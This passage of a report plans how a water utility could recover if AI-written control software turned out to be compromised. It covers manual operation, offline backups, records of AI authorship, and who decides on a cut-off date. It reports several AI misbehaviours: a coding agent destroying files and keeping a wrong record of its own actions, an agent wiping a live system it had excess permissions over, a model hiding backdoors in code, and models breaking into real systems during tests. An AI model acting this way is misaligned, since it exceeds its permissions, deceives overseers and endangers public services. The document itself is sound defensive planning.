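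Next, staff trace what each service relies on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that control equipment often depends on office systems for logins, clocks, security certificates, storage and the files that hold device settings. Maersk's dependence on its login directory delayed its recovery. To prepare for a compromise of AI-written code, the company also has to ask each supplier which AI tools and models its programmers use, and when they started using them. Compiling the list takes 60 working days, partly because suppliers are slow to answer.

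### How long people can do it by hand

If the company disconnected its control system, staff would have to visit the pumps and watch the treatment works themselves. Suppose 16 pumping stations are vital and each needs four visits a day, at an hour per visit including travel. That is 64 hours of work a day, or eight shifts. Keeping two people at each of the five works around the clock adds another 30 shifts, for a total of 38 a day, or 266 a week. If each person works five shifts a week, the company needs 54 people.

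The company has 35 people who know how to do this. They could cover every shift only by working 61 hours a week, which they might manage for a fortnight. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wants operators to be able to run their vital systems in isolation for three months, so the company trains 19 more people for five days each. Working out the rota and writing the procedures takes another 20 days, which brings this step to 115 days of staff time.

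The length of time staff can run the plant by hand also sets a deadline for the rebuild. If rebuilding the control system takes six weeks and staff can manage without it for only two, the company will end up reconnecting software it does not trust.

### What to store and what to record

The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells operators to keep tested, offline copies of the firmware, settings and procedures for every vital system, and to store spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly. The water company adds printed instructions and phone numbers, a list of digital fingerprints, a new set of administrator keys split between two safes, and 15 laptops that stay switched off. It keeps monthly copies for three years so that a copy from before a compromise still exists when the compromise is detected.

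The supplier's source code is harder to get because the company has no right to it. Under an *escrow agreement*, the supplier deposits the code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier cannot do the work. The deposit should include the build tools and the exact version of every library, and somebody should compile it once a year to check that nothing is missing. Setting up the store takes 80 days and costs £120,000 in equipment and fees.

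Staff should also be able to undo damage without the AI tool that caused it. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini coding agent to move some files. The agent failed to create the destination folder, did not detect the failure, and destroyed the files by moving them one by one to the missing folder. It could not undo the damage because its record of what it had done was wrong. Vanlightly recommends logging every operation before carrying it out, keeping old versions of data, and leaving some repairs to people.

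The company should start its AI records first, because it can build most of this store at any time but cannot go back and record who wrote last year's code. One record lists each change an AI tool made, with the model version, the date and the files. The other lists everything each tool has had permission to alter, with the dates that permission began and ended. The company has to require both records in its suppliers' contracts and keep copies where the tools cannot edit them. This takes about 25 days a year.

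The second record would be useful well before any sabotage. The Stack reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro wiped and recreated a live system in 2025, taking a cost-tracking service in China offline for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an engineer for giving the agent overly broad permissions, which someone reviewing a list of permissions might have noticed.

### Practising without AI

Four of the company's engineers spend one day a month on ordinary maintenance with their AI tools switched off. They change a pump's control program, read unfamiliar code and find faults using the manual. This should stop good programmers from getting badly out of practice, though a day a month is too little to make anyone a good programmer. The supplier needs a similar arrangement, because its programmers would do most of the rebuilding.

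Once a year, a team rebuilds the control system of one treatment works on blank machines, using only the offline store, while colleagues run the works by hand for 24 hours. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends isolating all vital systems together, because testing one alone may miss dependencies. A company that has never done this should probably work up to it. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), written for NIST, the US standards agency, treats recovery as a matter of degree, so the company could score an exercise by how much of the 60% target it met each hour.

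| Step | Working days, first year | Each later year | Use in an ordinary outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the vital services | 15 | 3 | Staff know what to restore first after a storm |
| List dependencies | 60 | 15 | Shortens the search for almost any fault |
| Prepare to work by hand | 115 | 40 | Power cuts and failed phone networks |
| Fill and test the offline store | 80 | 40 | Ransomware, failed disks, a bankrupt supplier |
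| Record AI authorship and permissions | 25 | 25 | Tracing an AI tool's honest mistakes |
| Practise without AI | 48 | 48 | Days when the AI service is down |
| Rehearse | 100 | 100 | All of the above |
| Total | 443 | 271 | |

The first year's work would occupy two full-time employees. At £400 a day, their labour would cost £177,000. Equipment brings the total to about £297,000, or 74 pence for each person the company supplies. Later years would cost about £138,000, including £30,000 for replacements. Only the AI records and the practice without AI are specific to AI, and they account for about a sixth of the first year's labour. A water company would have good reason to do the rest even if it had never bought an AI tool.

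### Who declares the cut-off date

Before anything goes wrong, the company's managers have to decide who can act and on what evidence. Even OpenAI took hours to begin stopping its tests after the alert of 19 July 2026. A water company would have to consult more people, some of whom would be asleep if the alert came at night.

| Evidence | First action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| A credible warning about a model or tool that a supplier uses | Stop installing updates and deleting backups; set a provisional cut-off date | The security manager on call |
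| A malicious change at another firm that uses the same model | Remove the tool's access and all remote access to the control system; start checking the vital services | The security manager and the control-room manager together |
| A malicious change in the company's own control software, or commands that no operator gave | Disconnect the control system and run by hand | The operations director, or the control-room manager if the director does not answer within 30 minutes |

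An organisation can take the first action on little evidence because it is easy to do and easy to reverse. It also protects the last clean backup, which an automated process might otherwise delete that night. Pausing updates for long is riskier, so somebody has to review urgent fixes one at a time. The later actions follow the Australian Cyber Security Centre's example of a fictitious electricity company. The company cuts off remote workers first, then other remote access, then office networks, and completely disconnects its most vital systems last.

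The provisional date should be the earliest plausible one, such as the day the supplier adopted the suspect model. Within 72 hours, a panel of three reviews the date and can move it, giving written reasons. At least one member should have had no part in choosing the AI tool or the supplier, because an early date embarrasses whoever chose them. The AI company will know the most about when its model changed, but it has an even stronger interest in a late date, so the panel should accept a later date from it only with evidence.

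Disconnecting the computers is also a separate decision from stopping the service. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution after a break-in to its office systems. Fuel shortages on the east coast lasted a week, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. In a water network, a loss of pressure can let dirty water into the pipes, so only the operations director can order the pumps to stop, after consulting public health officials.

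### Twelve companies and eight engineers

The supplier sells the same control software to 12 water companies, and eight of its engineers know the code well. If each company asked for four engineers for three weeks, the total would be 144 engineer-weeks, which would take the eight engineers 18 weeks. The last company would get its system back five weeks after the end of the three months it can run by hand.

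The companies could instead agree beforehand that the supplier will rebuild the common parts once. If that takes all eight engineers six weeks, and each company then needs four of them for half a week to fit its own settings, every company would be finished within nine weeks. But a mistake in the shared rebuild would reach all 12 companies, so two of them should compile it separately and compare the results.

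They also have to agree on who the supplier helps first. A sensible order starts with the companies whose staff can run the works by hand for the shortest time, but also gives weight to the hospitals and other critical customers each company supplies. Without an agreement, the supplier will probably start with its biggest customer or the one with the best contract. The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects operators in a crisis to compete for suppliers, incident responders, fuel and chemicals, and advises them to check what priority their contracts give them. However, a contract for priority support will help little if all 12 companies have one.

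Sharing clean machines helps less than sharing engineers. If the 12 companies kept 200 spare laptops in one warehouse, any one of them could use the laptops to recover from its own ransomware attack, but they would all need them in the same week if a model they all rely on were compromised. Each company should own enough for its vital services, as this company does with its 15, and share only the rest.

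### What governments already ask for

Official guidance already covers much of this plan. In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative that shares its name with the Australian programme. It tells operators of essential services to plan for a crisis in which they cannot trust their phone networks, internet connections or suppliers, and attackers are already inside their control systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. CISA also wants equipment makers to remove obstacles to isolation and recovery, and offers to assess some operators, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that CI Fortify is not binding, but expects regulators, insurers and courts to hold it against companies if they ignored the guidance.

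The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice. According to Rapid7's *Pen, Paper, and Preparedness*, the NCSC recommends that organisations go back to their pen-and-paper plans. It also asks operators to prepare for a "severe cyber threat", which TechRound describes as a period when a highly disruptive or destructive attack on essential services becomes much more likely.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further in that it is law. Since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms have had to restore backups on systems that are physically and logically separate from the originals, check the restored data for integrity, and keep a register of their technology suppliers. They must also have a way to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. DORA does not cover water companies, but its register is a good model for the list of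 AI tools.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recognises that backups may be untrustworthy after an attack, so it wants "known-good" copies kept offline. But it offers no way to tell whether a copy is good when the AI under suspicion wrote the software with permission, months before anyone made the copy. An operator could therefore follow all of this guidance and still preserve a compromised program.

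The NIST guide dates from 2016, years before AI coding assistants were in use, but its main advice still holds. Organisations should write a *playbook*, a set of recovery steps for a particular kind of attack, and decide beforehand what will start and end the recovery. The guide's two worked scenarios are a data breach and destructive malware. Bartock and colleagues also suggest that organisations without their own experts turn to a trustworthy outside firm, but if a widely used model is compromised, that firm might be using it too.

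Three publications on losing control of AI are aimed mainly at governments and AI developers, so a water company would still have to work out for itself which of its pump controllers to trust. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for containing an AI system that operates outside anyone's control, neutralising the threat and making institutions more resilient, and notes that very little earlier work deals with what to do after such an event begins. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments and developers build stronger safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security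 advisers during an AI crisis.

### The event may never happen

A sceptical finance director has a good case against the expense. No widespread compromise of AI-written code has come to light, while burst mains, floods and ransomware are certain to hit some water company every year. The people with the best view of the models also think the danger is small. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning that they could not readily undermine the checks on them unnoticed. One danger it considers is a model hiding backdoors in code to help later models. Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in their outside review for the evaluation group METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

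The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

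The protection that comes from AI systems' limited ability weakens as they become more capable. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from very low in February to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, which drew on much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also found the risk from the July models low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

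These assessments also cover only catastrophes caused by one company's models. They leave out a hijacked coding tool at a small supplier and a corrupted model from another developer, either of which could compromise the water company's pumps without meeting Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe.

The AI records and the practice without AI together cost about £29,000 a year. If they would save £2 million in a recovery, by narrowing the search and speeding up the repairs, they pay for themselves when the chance of needing them is above roughly 1.5% a year. Nobody can say with confidence whether it is. The records still look worth buying, because they cost only £10,000 of the total and also help with ordinary mistakes by AI tools, but the case for the practice days is weaker.

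### Prevention may be a better buy

A pound spent on patching and monitoring probably prevents more harm than a pound spent on rebuilding. The NCSC's chief executive said in June 2026 that many serious incidents are still possible because "the fundamentals are not in place", according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC also expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old equipment on a large scale. A company with shared passwords and unpatched controllers should therefore fix those first, and start only the AI records alongside.

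Beyond the basics, detection has limits that more spending does not remove. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the search had missed and which came to light only in August. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. So a leading AI company took seven months to find a break-in by its own model, even with access to the records. A water company has no such access and should expect to learn of a problem late.

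### The cure may be worse

The most serious objection is that a mass rebuild could do more damage than the compromise. Tired people would be dosing chlorine by hand. Restoring old software would bring back its flaws, and people would make mistakes in the new settings. An attacker who knew about the plan might not need to plant a backdoor, because a convincing rumour of one could get 12 water companies to disconnect themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre concedes that isolation is risky because systems miss their security updates, outsiders can see less of what is happening, and staff carry files in on USB sticks that may be infected.

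For this reason, the company should not rebuild everything automatically after a warning. On a warning alone, it only pauses updates and deletions. The billing system can stay in service, disconnected from the pumps, until the investigation ends. Engineers can build the new control system alongside the old one and switch over one treatment works at a time, switching back if water quality falls.

The panel could still choose wrongly, and a company that has rehearsed a rebuild may be too quick to carry one out. But an unprepared company faces the same choice with worse options. If it cannot run its pumps by hand, it has to keep using the suspect software or cut off the water.
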